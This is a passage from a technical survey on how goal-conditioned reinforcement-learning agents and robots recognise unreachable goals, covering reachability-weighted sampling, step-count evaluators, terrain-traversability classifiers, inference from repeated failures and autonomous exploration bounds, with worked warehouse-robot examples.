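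They replace the bell curve with a model that can have several peaks. To reduce the credit for lucky waypoints, they also use a learned quasimetric d to measure the detour that a waypoint w adds, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g), and give waypoints with large detours less weight in training. On a standard set of tasks, the new model accounted for most of the improvement, and the detour correction helped more on some tasks than on others.

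### Goals unlike any state in the log

No transition starts or ends inside a wall, so nothing in the log directly determines the value of a waypoint there. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with LEAP, the subgoal planner in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*. Their value function estimates how close the policy will get to a goal after a given number of steps. LEAP uses this estimate to score each leg of a plan, then searches for the plan whose worst leg has the best score.

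"Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies", which introduces LEAP, warns that a value function's estimates of reachability are reasonable only for goals that resemble the states in the training data. A search over all possible images could easily find a meaningless one that the network rates as reachable. LEAP therefore searches over the compact codes of a generative model trained on real images and penalizes codes that the model considers unlikely.

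This favors goals that look like real states, but the robot may be unable to reach a real state from where it is. For example, an image of the robot at its dock is realistic even when the robot is stuck in the storeroom. LEAP relies on the value function to reject that goal, while other planners train a separate classifier.

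## Classifiers trained to screen out unreachable goals

A screening classifier takes a state and a proposed goal and estimates whether the agent can reach the goal from that state. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, by Yang and Pajarinen, treats the task as positive-unlabeled learning. Zhao and colleagues instead train an evaluator on the recorded transitions, using a test of whether a state fulfills a goal.

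### Weighting goals by their value

Yang and Pajarinen want to improve training on a fixed log. Random goals help an agent join pieces of different runs, but they can make its policy worse. Many algorithms for fixed logs penalize a policy for departing from the logged actions, because value estimates for untried actions are unreliable. Suppose the robot once turned left at the junction on its way to shelf A. If training pairs that step with shelf B as a random goal, the penalty pushes the robot to turn left when someone asks for shelf B. If the goal is unreachable, imitating any logged action is useless.

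Their method, Reachability Weighted Sampling, gives such pairs less weight:

1. Pair logged states and actions with goals from hindsight relabeling. These are the positives.
2. Pair logged states and actions with goals drawn at random from the whole log. These are the unlabeled examples.
3. Train a classifier C on the two samples, using the positive-unlabeled loss with the floor that Kiryo and colleagues introduced.
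4. During policy training, weight each random goal by exp(C), divided by the average of exp(C) over a batch of random goals.

The classifier's only input is Q(s, g, a), the learned value of goal g after action a in state s. Because the reward is −1 per step, a value closer to zero means an earlier arrival. The classifier is a logistic curve, so training adjusts only its midpoint and steepness. Its updates alternate one at a time with updates to the values and the policy. In the paper's printed loss, a misplaced minus sign, presumably a mistake, turns the lower bound into an upper bound, so implementing the formula literally would produce a classifier that accepts everything.

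Since the curve rises with Q, it keeps the goals in the order Q gives them. If the network wrongly gives the locked room a higher Q value than shelf B, the room also gets the higher score, however many positives the log contains. Positive-unlabeled learning only sets the Q value at which scores fall from near 1 to near 0.

The curve is flat at the top so that a goal 2 steps away is sampled about as often as one 10 steps away, as Yang and Pajarinen want. But it is also flat at the bottom, where it gives distant goals and impossible ones nearly the same value. The table uses the previous section's values for a discount factor of 0.99 and assumes a curve with a midpoint of −50 and a steepness of 0.1.

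| Steps to the goal | Q | Score C | Weight before averaging, exp(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| 100 | −63.4 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| 300 | −95.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Unreachable | −100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

These weights never exclude a goal. C lies between 0 and 1, so exp(C) lies between 1 and about 2.72, and even a perfect classifier would give a reachable goal only 2.72 times the weight of an unreachable one. If 60% of the random goals are reachable, perfect weighting raises their share of the training to 80%, and if only 10% are reachable, to 23%.

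Yang and Pajarinen chose the exponential because learned values are often too low for reachable goals, and weighting by C itself could remove those goals from training. They write that they prefer false positives and do not aim to identify reachability accurately.

They also set the class prior to 0.5 by hand, which can make scores too high or too low depending on the true share of reachable goals. With this prior, an ideal classifier not restricted to a logistic curve gives a goal the score 0.5 · P/F, capped at 1. If only 10% of the random goals are reachable, even a kind of goal that is reachable one time in five has a P/F of 2 and gets the top score. If 90% are reachable, a goal that is certain to be reachable scores only 0.56. A wrong prior does little harm in training because the exponential keeps the weights close together. It would do more harm if a planner used the same scores to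 accept or refuse goals.

The positives are also a biased sample, since they include only goals that the agent reached within one run. In the small warehouse, no run goes from the dock to the storeroom, so that pair is never a positive. A classifier that received the goal might label the trip impossible. This one receives only the value, and if value learning has joined the two runs, the storeroom's value from the dock is as high as that of many positives. The classifier therefore gets the evidence from transitions through Q, along with any errors in Q. Yang and Pajarinen name the reliance on accurate Q-values as a limitation.

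### What the weighting does for robot arms and hands

The tests covered six simulated tasks. In two, an arm pushes or picks up an object, and in the other four, a robot hand turns a block or an egg to a required position. Half of each log came from an expert policy and half from random movements. Yang and Pajarinen trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and compared the returns of the resulting policies.

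Weighting raised the average score of TD3BC, an algorithm that penalizes departures from the logged actions, on all six tasks. The largest gain was on HandBlock-Z, which requires turning a block around one axis, where the score rose from 32.8 to 49.4. The paper's abstract highlights this result, but both scores have standard errors of about 8, so the gain is only about one and a half times its own standard error. ReBRAC, a related algorithm, scored 28.8 on this task without weighting. Its score with weighting is 28.7 in one table and 35.6 in another, for what appears to be the same experiment.

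They repeated the tests with fewer expert runs in the log. The table shows TD3BC's scores with and without weighting on four of the tasks. It omits the other two because the paper swaps their labels between its tables.

| Expert share of the log | FetchPush | FetchPick | HandBlock-Z | HandEggRotate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 → 34.2 | 28.2 → 31.6 | 32.8 → 49.4 | 34.0 → 48.2 |
| 30% | 11.8 → 30.1 | 16.7 → 26.2 | 23.2 → 27.4 | 26.7 → 31.8 |
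| 10% | 4.6 → 28.3 | 3.6 → 23.8 | 17.9 → 17.5 | 7.8 → 20.7 |

On the two arm tasks, the method's gain grows as the log contains fewer expert runs. On FetchPush it rises from 6 points to 18 and then to 24, and at 10% expert runs it is nearly six times its standard error, which makes it much stronger evidence for the method than the result in the abstract. Yang and Pajarinen conclude that the method has diminishing returns when expert runs are few, which is true of HandBlock-Z, where the gain disappears at 10%.

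The arm tasks also make it less clear what the weights measure. An arm can push an object to almost any place on the table where another run left it, so few of the random goals in FetchPush can be strictly unreachable. But Q is also low for actions that bring the object no closer to a given goal, and a log of mostly random movements contains many of these. The improvement probably comes mainly from giving these actions less weight, and we can't tell from returns alone how much of it, if any, comes from recognizing impossible goals.

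The paper examines reachability directly only in a picture of a maze. The log contains three types of run, including runs from the top right to the bottom left and the reverse. Yang and Pajarinen placed the agent in the top right corner and colored every position by its weight. Their method gave low weights to unreachable areas, such as the bottom right, and higher weights to reachable ones. A rival method, density weighting, gave high weights to some clearly unreachable positions. Yang and Pajarinen don't count how many positions each method weighted correctly.

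### Learning how many steps a goal takes

The evaluator of Zhao and colleagues is an addition to planners that generate their own targets, and its purpose is to reject the infeasible ones. It estimates D(s, g), the number of steps that the agent's policy takes to reach target g from state s. For each recorded transition from s to s′, training moves the estimate toward a new value:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

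D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ fulfills the target g, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without fulfilling it. This rule requires a goal test but no labels for impossible targets.

Suppose that in the small warehouse the untrained network estimates that the locked room is 3 steps from the dock, the corridor and the storeroom. Every transition from these places leads to one of them, so each round of updates adds one step to the estimate, which rises to 4, then 5, and never settles. If the goal is the storeroom and the policy heads there, the goal test fixes the distance at 0 on arrival, and the estimates settle at 1 step from the corridor and 2 from the dock.

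A network can't output an infinite number, so the evaluator outputs a histogram with bins for 1 step, 2 steps and so on. The experiments used 16 bins, and the last one also held all longer times and "never". The estimate for an impossible target moves toward the last bin and stays there instead of growing without limit. With exact updates, the estimate for the locked room would reach the last bin in 13 rounds.

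The histogram also distinguishes chance from distance. The ten-step ramp route and the shelf 79 steps away had the same discounted value, but the histogram puts half of the ramp route's probability in bin 10 and half in the last bin, and all of the distant shelf's probability in the last bin.

The locked room also has all its probability in the last bin. With 16 bins, the evaluator can determine only whether a target is reachable within 15 steps, but even an unobstructed trip between opposite corners of a 12-by-12 grid takes 22. The 15-step range may be enough for a planner that looks for nearby intermediate targets, and a designer can add bins to extend it.

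The estimate also depends on the policy. If a robot always turns right, the estimate for a shelf on its left moves to the last bin, even though a better policy could reach the shelf. Zhao and colleagues train the evaluator alongside the agent, so the estimate can fall again once the robot learns to turn left.

More seriously, the update raises the estimate for every target that no recorded transition fulfills. If the robot has never reached shelf B, the estimate for shelf B rises just as it does for the locked room, unless the network generalizes from shelves the robot has reached.

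### Where the training targets come from

An update can correct the evaluator only on the kinds of state and target used in training. Most agents train on targets they have achieved, but then have to judge generated ones. Zhao and colleagues warn on their conference poster that this mismatch causes false evaluations that more training can't fix, so they draw the training targets from three sources.

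| Source of the target | Share | Mistakes it reduces | Example in the sword-and-shield world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same episode | 50% | wrong distances to nearby feasible targets | a cell the agent entered three steps later |
| Other episodes on the same map | 25% | accepting real states that are closed off from here, and rejecting distant feasible ones | holding only the shield, for an agent that holds only the sword |
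| The generator | 25% | accepting states that can't exist | the agent in a cell with lava on all sides |

Targets from the same episode include earlier states as well as later ones. After the agent picks up the sword, its earlier, empty-handed states are examples of targets it can no longer reach. But an episode in which the agent takes the sword first never contains a state with only the shield. Pairing it with an episode in which the agent took the shield first lets the evaluator learn that the agent can't get from having only the sword to having only the shield.

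No episode contains a state that can't exist, so only the generator can supply such targets. Zhao and colleagues generate them during training, which keeps the examples up to date as the generator changes. Some generated targets are feasible, but they aren't mislabeled, because the evaluator applies the same update to every target. A method that counted all generated targets as failures would push its estimates for the feasible ones toward zero too.

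The mixture involves a tradeoff, because each target from another episode or from the generator replaces a nearby one, and nearby feasible targets matter most for planning. In comparisons of different mixtures, more generated targets reduced errors on states that can't exist, and more targets from other episodes reduced errors on closed-off states. Targets from other episodes sometimes reduced errors on nonexistent states too, probably because more varied data improved generalization.

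A designer can also train the generator to propose fewer unreachable targets. A generator trained only on later states of the same episode proposed them much less often than one trained on any state in the episode or on other episodes. It still proposed some, and Zhao considers rejecting targets afterward more widely applicable than trying to repair each generator.

### Tests on worlds with known answers

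On a small grid, dynamic programming can use the complete map to compute the true number of steps to every target. Zhao and colleagues checked the evaluator against these step counts in the sword-and-shield world and in RandDistShift, a simpler world where the agent only has to cross a lava field to reach a goal. Nothing the agent does can close off any part of RandDistShift, so the only infeasible targets there are states that can't exist. In the main experiments, agents trained on 50 maps of 12 by 12 cells for 1.5 million steps. The researchers then tested the planners on 80 new maps, some with less lava than in training and some with more, and repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

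The evaluator was added to three agents, Skipper, LEAP and Dyna. Skipper builds a graph of generated targets, estimates how hard it is to travel between them and looks for the best route. When the evaluator rejects a target, Skipper loses one connection and can use the others. LEAP, the subgoal planner described earlier, has no such alternatives. Dyna imagines the next state after an action and updates its values as if the step had happened. It doesn't try to reach these imagined targets.

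| Agent | World | Result with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | sword and shield | smaller errors on feasible and infeasible targets, fewer infeasible plans, more success on new maps |
| Skipper | RandDistShift | the same, but with less room for improvement, since it already did well |
| LEAP | sword and shield, 8 by 8 | fewer infeasible subgoals, more success on new maps |
| LEAP | RandDistShift | the same, with a larger gain in success |
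| Dyna | both | more accurate values, better performance on the training maps |
| Random walk | both, with targets of up to five cells | estimates approached the true distances |

LEAP failed too often on the 12-by-12 sword-and-shield maps for Zhao and colleagues to analyze the results, so they used smaller maps with at most three subgoals per plan. About 8% of the generator's targets are infeasible, so if a planner picked three targets at random, about 22% of its chains would contain at least one infeasible target. The real figure can be higher, because LEAP's search favors impossible shortcuts.

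Suppose a screen rejects 90% of the infeasible targets and wrongly rejects 5% of the feasible ones. Of 1,000 generated targets, it would reject 72 of the 80 infeasible ones and 46 of the 920 feasible ones. Only 2.7% of random chains would then contain an infeasible target, although almost 40% of the rejections would be mistakes. Those mistakes matter less for a planner that can easily generate more targets than for a robot that refuses requests from people. Zhao and colleagues plot the evaluator's errors in estimated distance but don't report its rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

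With Dyna, the evaluator cancels an update if it estimates less than a 5% chance that the imagined state would follow in one step. This threshold also discards real but rare events. If the latch on the locked room slips open once in 10,000 pushes, Dyna would never learn from an imagined push that opens it.

The goal test is easy to write for a grid, where two states are either identical or different. To try the evaluator on Atari video games, Zhao and colleagues added it to DreamerV2, an agent that represents each game screen by a learned code and imagines future codes. These codes almost never repeat exactly, so the team invented a test that treats two states as the same if their codes are close, relative to how much codes usually vary, and if the agent predicts similar values and rewards for both. If the test is too strict, feasible targets never count as reached and drift toward infinity.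 A test that is too loose might count a picture of the locked room as reached whenever the robot stands in a similar-looking corridor.

After 100,000 steps of play, the evaluator had made a negligible difference to the Atari scores. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the codes were still changing for much of that time, but they didn't have the computing power for longer runs. In his thesis, Zhao lists the focus on grid worlds as a limitation. He adds that some planners propose targets without ever checking whether they have reached them. In those cases, the evaluator has no goal test to use.

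### A class prior or a goal test

The two methods differ in what a designer has to supply and in what can mislead them.

| | Reachability Weighted Sampling | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that a goal is reachable | its value is as high as those of goals reached later in the same run | recorded transitions lead to a state that passes the goal test |
| Signs that it is unreachable | its value is lower than those of most positives | the estimated number of steps keeps rising |
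| Choices by the designer | class prior | goal test, number of bins, threshold for rejection |
| Goals in training | places in the log | places in the log and generated targets |
| Effect on a doubtful goal | less weight | rejection |

Yang and Pajarinen also use transitions and a goal test, since their values come from a reward that depends on whether the object is close enough to the goal. Positive-unlabeled learning adds only the cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how many of the sampled goals are reachable. If users start to propose the locked room more often and the share of reachable proposals falls from 60% to 30%, the correct class prior changes too, even though shelf B is still the same number of steps from the dock. The evaluator's cut-off is a time limit and a probability, such as 15 steps and 5%, which a designer can choose without knowing what people will propose.

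The two methods also differ in whether they can train on the locked room. Reachability Weighted Sampling draws its random goals from the log, where the room never appears, so the room's score depends entirely on how the network generalizes. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator can train on the room if the generator proposes it, but if the robot has never tried the door, the estimate for that action still depends on how the network generalizes.

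Hidden obstacles mislead both methods in different ways. Suppose again that pallets block the aisle on a quarter of the trips, that the robot's state doesn't show this, and that the robot tries to enter once per trip. A positive-unlabeled learner may learn that the shelves are always reachable, for the reasons given earlier. In the evaluator's data, moving forward leads into the aisle three times in four and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The update rule treats these as independent chances at every step, which gives a 99.6% probability of entering within four attempts. The true probability is 75% however often the robot tries, because a blocked aisle stays blocked for the whole trip.

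### Ground that a robot has driven over

Outdoor robots face a similar problem when they learn from camera images which ground they can cross. A robot can label the pixels where its wheels have been as passable, but the rest of the image has no labels. Because the robot steers around trees and ditches, it collects hardly any examples of impassable ground. Much of the unlabeled ground is also passable but was not on the robot's route.

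*Image-based scene recognition for robot navigation considering traversable plants* (2021) explicitly treats this as positive-unlabeled learning and adapts Elkan and Noto's method to plants that a robot can drive through. That method relies on SCAR, which is doubtful if the robot prefers the middle of a path. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) introduced LORT, which takes its labels from past vehicle tracks and combines positive-unlabeled learning with a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable a terrain patch's features are.

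*Wild Visual Navigation* (2024) describes a system that trains while the robot drives. It pushes the score of unlabeled ground toward zero if the ground looks unlike anything the robot has crossed, and leaves the score alone if it looks similar. The score of a new kind of terrain can recover once the robot drives over it. The designer sets the cut-off by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. To measure that rate, the system counts all unfamiliar ground as impassable, although some of it may be passable. Suppose 30% of the unfamiliar patches are passable. A classifier that accepted half of these, and no impassable patch, would have a measured false-positive rate of 15% and a true rate of zero.

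In *SyNeT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured error rates against human labels on 900 test images from RELLIS-3D, a collection of off-road scenes. They counted grass, dirt, asphalt, concrete and mud as passable. Because the labels describe the type of surface, a particular robot might still get stuck in mud labeled passable.

| Method | Impassable pixels accepted | Passable pixels rejected |
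|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 45.5% | 27.3% |
| LORT (positive-unlabeled) | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| V-STRONG (presumed negatives) | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| LORT with painted obstacles | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| V-STRONG with painted obstacles | 8.3% | 4.9% |

The anomaly detector proposed by Schmid and others in 2022 learns to reconstruct images of ground the robot has driven over, and treats ground it reconstructs badly as impassable. Its error rates show that familiarity is an unreliable sign of passability, since safe ground can look new and dangerous ground can be easy to reconstruct. LORT also learns from the unlabeled part of the image and makes far fewer errors of both kinds. V-STRONG uses a general-purpose image model to extend the driven area to regions that look similar, and counts everything else as negative, including any passable ground the extension missed.

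The last two rows show the effect of Kim and colleagues' method. An image generator paints obstacles such as rocks, logs and tree stumps into a fifth of the training images, and training treats the painted pixels as impassable. The method was mainly meant to stop robots from accepting dangerous ground, but for LORT the share of impassable pixels accepted fell only from 10.0% to 8.7%, while the share of passable pixels rejected fell from 11.0% to 3.0%. This may be because training now has pixels labeled impassable to contrast with the driven ground, so it relies less on ordinary unlabeled ground for that contrast.

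The painted obstacles didn't have to look realistic. On images that Kim and colleagues collected themselves, V-STRONG's AUC was 0.958 without painted obstacles, 0.973 with hand-picked good ones, and 0.982 with an unfiltered set in which 80% were low quality. Most of the benefit came from painting obstacles into 10% to 20% of the images.

Like the generated targets of Zhao and colleagues, painted obstacles give a classifier examples that the robot would never record. However, the designer decides in advance that a painted rock is impassable, whereas the evaluator determines whether a generated target is feasible by applying the goal test to recorded transitions. The painted examples therefore cover only the dangers the designer thought of. Kim and colleagues also tested the classifiers on scenes with painted obstacles, where LORT accepted 11.7% of impassable pixels without the new training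 and 10.3% with it. The human-labeled scenes are a better test of real hazards, because the painted obstacles in the test scenes came from the same process as those in training.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show whether a goal is reachable, because it classifies each patch of ground separately. A level field on the far side of a river is passable, but the robot may have no way to get there. A planner still has to find an unbroken strip of accepted ground from the robot to the goal. If the classifier wrongly accepts even one patch, such as deep water that looks like a wet road, the planner can find a route that the robot can't follow.

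## What a failed attempt shows

A robot that sets out on an impossible route will fail, and if it records the goal along with the failure, it has some evidence about that goal. If it can choose its goals, it can collect more evidence by trying again. But a poor policy or bad luck can also cause a failure.

### Counting failures

Suppose that 40% of proposed goals are impossible, as in the warehouse, and that each try at a possible goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the other tries. A possible goal then produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, while an impossible goal always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a goal is impossible after n failures is

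0.4/(0.4 + 0.6·(1 − p)^n).

| Chance of success per try | After 10 failures | After 20 failures | After 100 failures | Failures needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 166 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1,674 |

Ten failures are fairly strong evidence that a goal is impossible if a possible goal takes five tries on average, but weak evidence if it takes fifty. If the robot knows only that p is above zero, no number of failures is enough, because p could always be so small that the failures barely change the original 40%. A known lower bound on p solves this. If every possible goal succeeds at least one time in five, 16 failures are always enough for 95% confidence that the goal is impossible.

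Knowing how success rates vary among possible goals also helps, but the robot may need far more failures to conclude that a goal is impossible. Suppose half of the possible goals succeed with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.002. After 20 failures, the goal is almost certainly not in the easier half, and the probability that it is impossible rises to 0.58. That probability is only 0.62 after 100 failures and reaches 0.95 after about 1,330.

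The calculation also assumes that each try has an independent chance of success. A robot that repeats the same route learns nothing more by failing again. If that route works for one in five achievable goals, the probability that the goal is impossible is 0.45 after one failure and remains 0.45 after a hundred.

Whether a goal is hard or impossible matters little when the robot decides whether to try once more. After ten failures, the next try succeeds with probability 0.028 if p is 0.2 and 0.011 if p is 0.02. Trying again is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than 35 times the loss from failure in the first case, and 90 times in the second. The distinction matters more when the robot decides what to practice, because practice can raise the success rate at a hard goal but not at an impossible one.

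### Pooling failures across goals

A robot can also combine failures at similar goals. In the active learning model of Mansouri and colleagues, described earlier, an attempt at a reachable goal succeeds with probability ω. Each failure is uninformative about its own goal, but the overall success rate across a group of goals can show how many of them are reachable.

Suppose a corridor is 100 meters long, with a locked door at an unknown distance and proposed goals spread evenly along it. The robot succeeds at half of the goals in front of the door, so ω is 0.5. It has already reached a goal at 40 meters, so only the goals from 40 to 100 meters are in doubt. If the door were at 70 meters or beyond, at least half of these goals would be reachable, and at least a quarter of the tries should succeed. If only one in six succeeds over many tries, the door is probably nearer than 70 meters. The robot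 can then limit its tries to goals from 40 to 70 meters and repeat the process.

If the robot knows the class prior π, it can set the limit sooner. With π = 0.6, the door must be at 60 meters, because 60% of the proposals fall within that distance. In general, knowing π doesn't determine the limit at once, but it guarantees that a certain share of the doubtful goals are reachable, so the robot keeps succeeding at some of the goals it tries.

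That share depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures how much of the goal space stays in doubt when all remaining hypotheses are nearly right. In the corridor, hypotheses that are wrong about at most 5% of goals place the door within 5 meters of its true position, on either side. They disagree about 10% of the goals, so θ is 2. For VC dimension d, error ε and confidence 1 − δ, the number of tries needed with a known π grows at most as

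θ²·ln(1/ε)·(d·ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ω.

Reducing the permitted error from 10% to 0.1% increases this roughly threefold, whereas a learner that tries goals at random needs about 100 times as many reached goals. Dividing by ω is unavoidable, because answers arrive in proportion to it. If π is unknown, the bound has a second term,

θ·(d·ln(θ/π) + ln(1/δ))/(π²·ω),

which covers the cost of estimating ω. It doesn't depend on ε, but it becomes large when few proposals are reachable. If π falls from 0.6 to 0.06, this term grows more than a hundredfold.

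The actual algorithm lowers the limit much less readily than the corridor example does, because it has to work for any hypothesis class. It lowers the limit only when the success rate falls below the estimate of ω divided by 128θ, which is about 0.2% in the corridor. With ε and δ both at 0.05, each test of the limit takes about 24,000 tries. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of tries grows than for planning a robot's work.

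The theorem also doesn't cover repeated tries at one goal. In the model, chance decides once for each goal whether the robot will get an answer, so a second try gives the same result as the first. Mansouri and colleagues assume that goals come from a continuous distribution, in which no exact goal recurs. They warn that learning may be impossible when goals do recur, as they would in the warehouse, which has only three. If the first try at a common goal brings no answer, the learner may have no other way to find out about it. Mansouri and colleagues suggest letting the learner decline to classify such goals but leave the analysis for future work.

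### When skill varies

The algorithm assumes that the robot has the same success rate at every reachable goal, which is the constant propensity that SCAR requires. Suppose the door is at 90 meters, and the robot succeeds half the time up to 60 meters but only once in 1,000 tries beyond that. About one in six of its tries between 40 and 100 meters will succeed, the same rate as if the door were at 60 meters. The reasoning in the corridor example would then wrongly exclude every goal from 70 to 90 meters. The robot is unlikely to discover the mistake, because it tries only goals that are still in doubt.

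The algorithm makes this worse by estimating ω from goals that every remaining hypothesis accepts, and these goals tend to resemble ones the robot has already reached. A robot that is good at nearby goals will therefore overestimate how often it will succeed at distant ones.

If the robot improves with practice, its early failures are weaker evidence that a goal is impossible than its later ones. Suppose it fails ten times when its chance of success, if the goal is possible, is 0.02, then improves to 0.2 and fails ten more times. The probability that the goal is impossible is 0.88, compared with 0.98 if all 20 failures had come at the higher skill. Weighing the old failures correctly requires knowing how good the robot was at the time, which is hard to measure for a goal it has never reached.

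### States within L steps

A limit on how long a goal may take can provide the missing minimum success rate. Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, studied an agent that has no rewards and has to learn to navigate around its starting state. It aims to reach "L-controllable" states, which some policy can reach from the start in at most L steps on average. Such a policy must arrive within 2L steps at least half the time, since otherwise the average would be above L. Ten attempts of 2L steps each with that policy would therefore all fail with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

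The agent can also return to its starting state from anywhere with a single reset action, so the ten-step ramp route has a finite average time. If the robot falls into the pit on the last step half the time, the route takes 21 steps on average, because the robot makes an average of one failed ten-step trip and one reset before the ten-step trip that succeeds. A room behind a latch that slips open once in 10,000 pushes is L-controllable only if L is at least about 10,000.

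Even with resets, the number of steps needed to find every L-controllable state can grow exponentially with L. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* that the route to such a state may pass through states that are not L-controllable. For example, suppose a lift takes the robot to one of 20 floors at random, and each floor has a chute to the same archive. If the robot knows where the chutes are, it can always reach the archive in two steps. But reaching any particular floor takes 39 steps on average, so the robot can't easily return to a floor to look for its chute.

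The guarantees therefore cover only "incrementally" L-controllable states, which the agent can reach by acting only in states it already controls and resetting everywhere else. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) shows that these states form layers. In the small warehouse with L = 3, the robot starts with the dock. From there it can add the corridor, and from the corridor, the storeroom. No further layer adds any states, so the locked room is never included.

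DisCo, the algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. Go to every controlled state and try every action there a set number of times. Any new states it finds become candidates.
2. Set aside candidates that no single action in a controlled state reaches with an estimated probability of at least (1 − ε/2)/L.
3. Make an optimistic estimate of the average number of steps to each remaining candidate.
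4. If the lowest estimate is at most L, add that candidate to the controlled states. Otherwise stop.

With L = 10 and a permitted error of ε = 1 step, the cut-off in the second step is 0.05. If the robot has at most a 5% chance of entering a state at each step, it needs at least 20 steps on average, so the state is well outside the limit.

When DisCo stops, the following holds with a chosen level of confidence: its list contains every incrementally L-controllable state, and for each listed state it has a policy that gets there in at most L + ε steps on average. Like the earlier proof from nine transitions, this lets the robot rule out the locked room without ever choosing it as a goal. A state missing from the list may still be reachable, but getting there may take too many steps, depend on an unlikely outcome, or require a route like the one to the archive.

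Later algorithms need fewer exploration steps to give this guarantee. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) introduced VALAE and proved the first lower bound on the number of steps any algorithm needs. Chen and colleagues followed with LAE. The table compares these with DisCo and with UcbExplore, Lim and Auer's original algorithm. In the table, ε is the permitted error as a share of L, A is the number of actions, S is the number of incrementally controllable states within about L steps, S₂ is the number within 2L steps, and Γ is the largest number of these states that one action can lead to. The example uses L = 10, ε = 0.1, A = 4, S = 100, S₂ = 400 and Γ = 2.

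| Algorithm | Steps of exploration grow as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore | L³·S·A/ε³ | 400 million |
| DisCo | L³·S·Γ·A/ε² | 80 million |
| VALAE | L·S₂·A/ε² | 1.6 million |
| LAE | L·S·Γ·A/ε² | 800,000 |
| Lower bound | L·S·A/ε² | 400,000 |

The example leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. Chen and colleagues show that S₂ is exponentially larger than S in some worlds, which makes VALAE's bound much worse there, but LAE isn't always much more efficient than VALAE.

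The amount of exploration DisCo needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of states, so a state description can include billions of impossible combinations without adding much to it. But the robot must recognize each state it can control and return to it many times, which is impractical if every state is a new camera image.

### Training on the goal that was missed

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) trains a neural-network policy to imitate relabeled trajectories and ignores the goals the robot was originally given. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) introduces GCSL-NF, which adds negative feedback from the original goal.

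One network scores how likely each action is to lead to a goal, and the robot takes the highest-scoring action. A second network estimates whether two states are close together. It trains on pairs of states from the robot's own trajectories, treating states a few steps apart in the same run as close and states farther apart or from different runs as distant. The method therefore needs no map or external reward.

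Suppose the second network gives shelf A and shelf B a similarity of 0.02. After a trip meant for shelf B ends at shelf A, training pushes the score for shelf B toward 0.02 for every action the robot took. This lowers the score for the wrong turn at the junction, but also for the two correct forward moves. If other trips reach shelf B, they can raise the scores for those forward moves again.

Lower scores can also make the robot try something new, since an action it hasn't tried may now have the highest score. Zhang and colleagues tested this by first training the policy to move right whatever the goal was. GCSL never recovered, because relabeling turned each trip to the right into a success for a goal on the right. With negative feedback, the policy performed almost as well as it would have without the bias. So negative feedback can help a robot reach a goal on its left that seemed impossible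 under its old policy.

The table shows the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, in some of their simulated tasks. Contrastive learning here means the method of Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

| Task | GCSL | Contrastive learning | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| Space with an obstacle | 0.341 | 0.213 | 0.152 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.781 | 0.668 | 0.495 |
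| Pushing a puck | 0.306 | 0.465 | 0.078 |

Negative feedback helped most on tasks where the direct route doesn't work or the robot has to complete an intermediate step, such as reaching the puck. When Zhang and colleagues tried each kind of feedback alone on the obstacle task, the policy got stuck with only relabeled successes and improved slowly with only negative feedback. The original goals contributed a growing share of the training loss as the policy improved.

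None of these tests concerns impossible goals. If the robot never gets near shelf B, negative feedback pushes the scores of the actions it tries toward zero, just as it does for the locked room. Screening proposals by these scores could therefore reject both the shelf and the room. GCSL-NF itself draws goals from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't reject any and would keep trying to reach the room as well as the shelf. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from the signal why an attempt failed. They list impossible goals among the possible causes, along with bad actions, outside disturbances, faulty motors and incomplete observations.

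A score of zero can also mean that an action is forbidden. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the training target to zero for any action that would enter a danger zone. The policy learned to go around the zone and mostly kept doing so after they removed the restrictions. The robot could physically enter the zone, so the low score reflected the designers' rule and not a limit on what the robot could reach.

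### Learning progress

We can look at whether an agent is getting better at a goal instead of whether it fails. Learning progress is the change in an agent's success rate at a goal over time. An agent that practices the goals with the most progress spends little time on mastered or impossible goals, because its success rate at them doesn't change. If we add a high shelf that the warehouse robot could learn to reach, the robot might have the following record.

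| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Shelf B | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| High shelf | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Locked room | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The robot will sensibly practice going to shelf B. But the high shelf and the locked room have the same record, so it will neglect both. It can also miss real progress by chance. If its success rate at a goal rises from 2% to 10% and it measures each rate with ten tries, there is a 28% chance that all 20 tries fail and it measures no progress.

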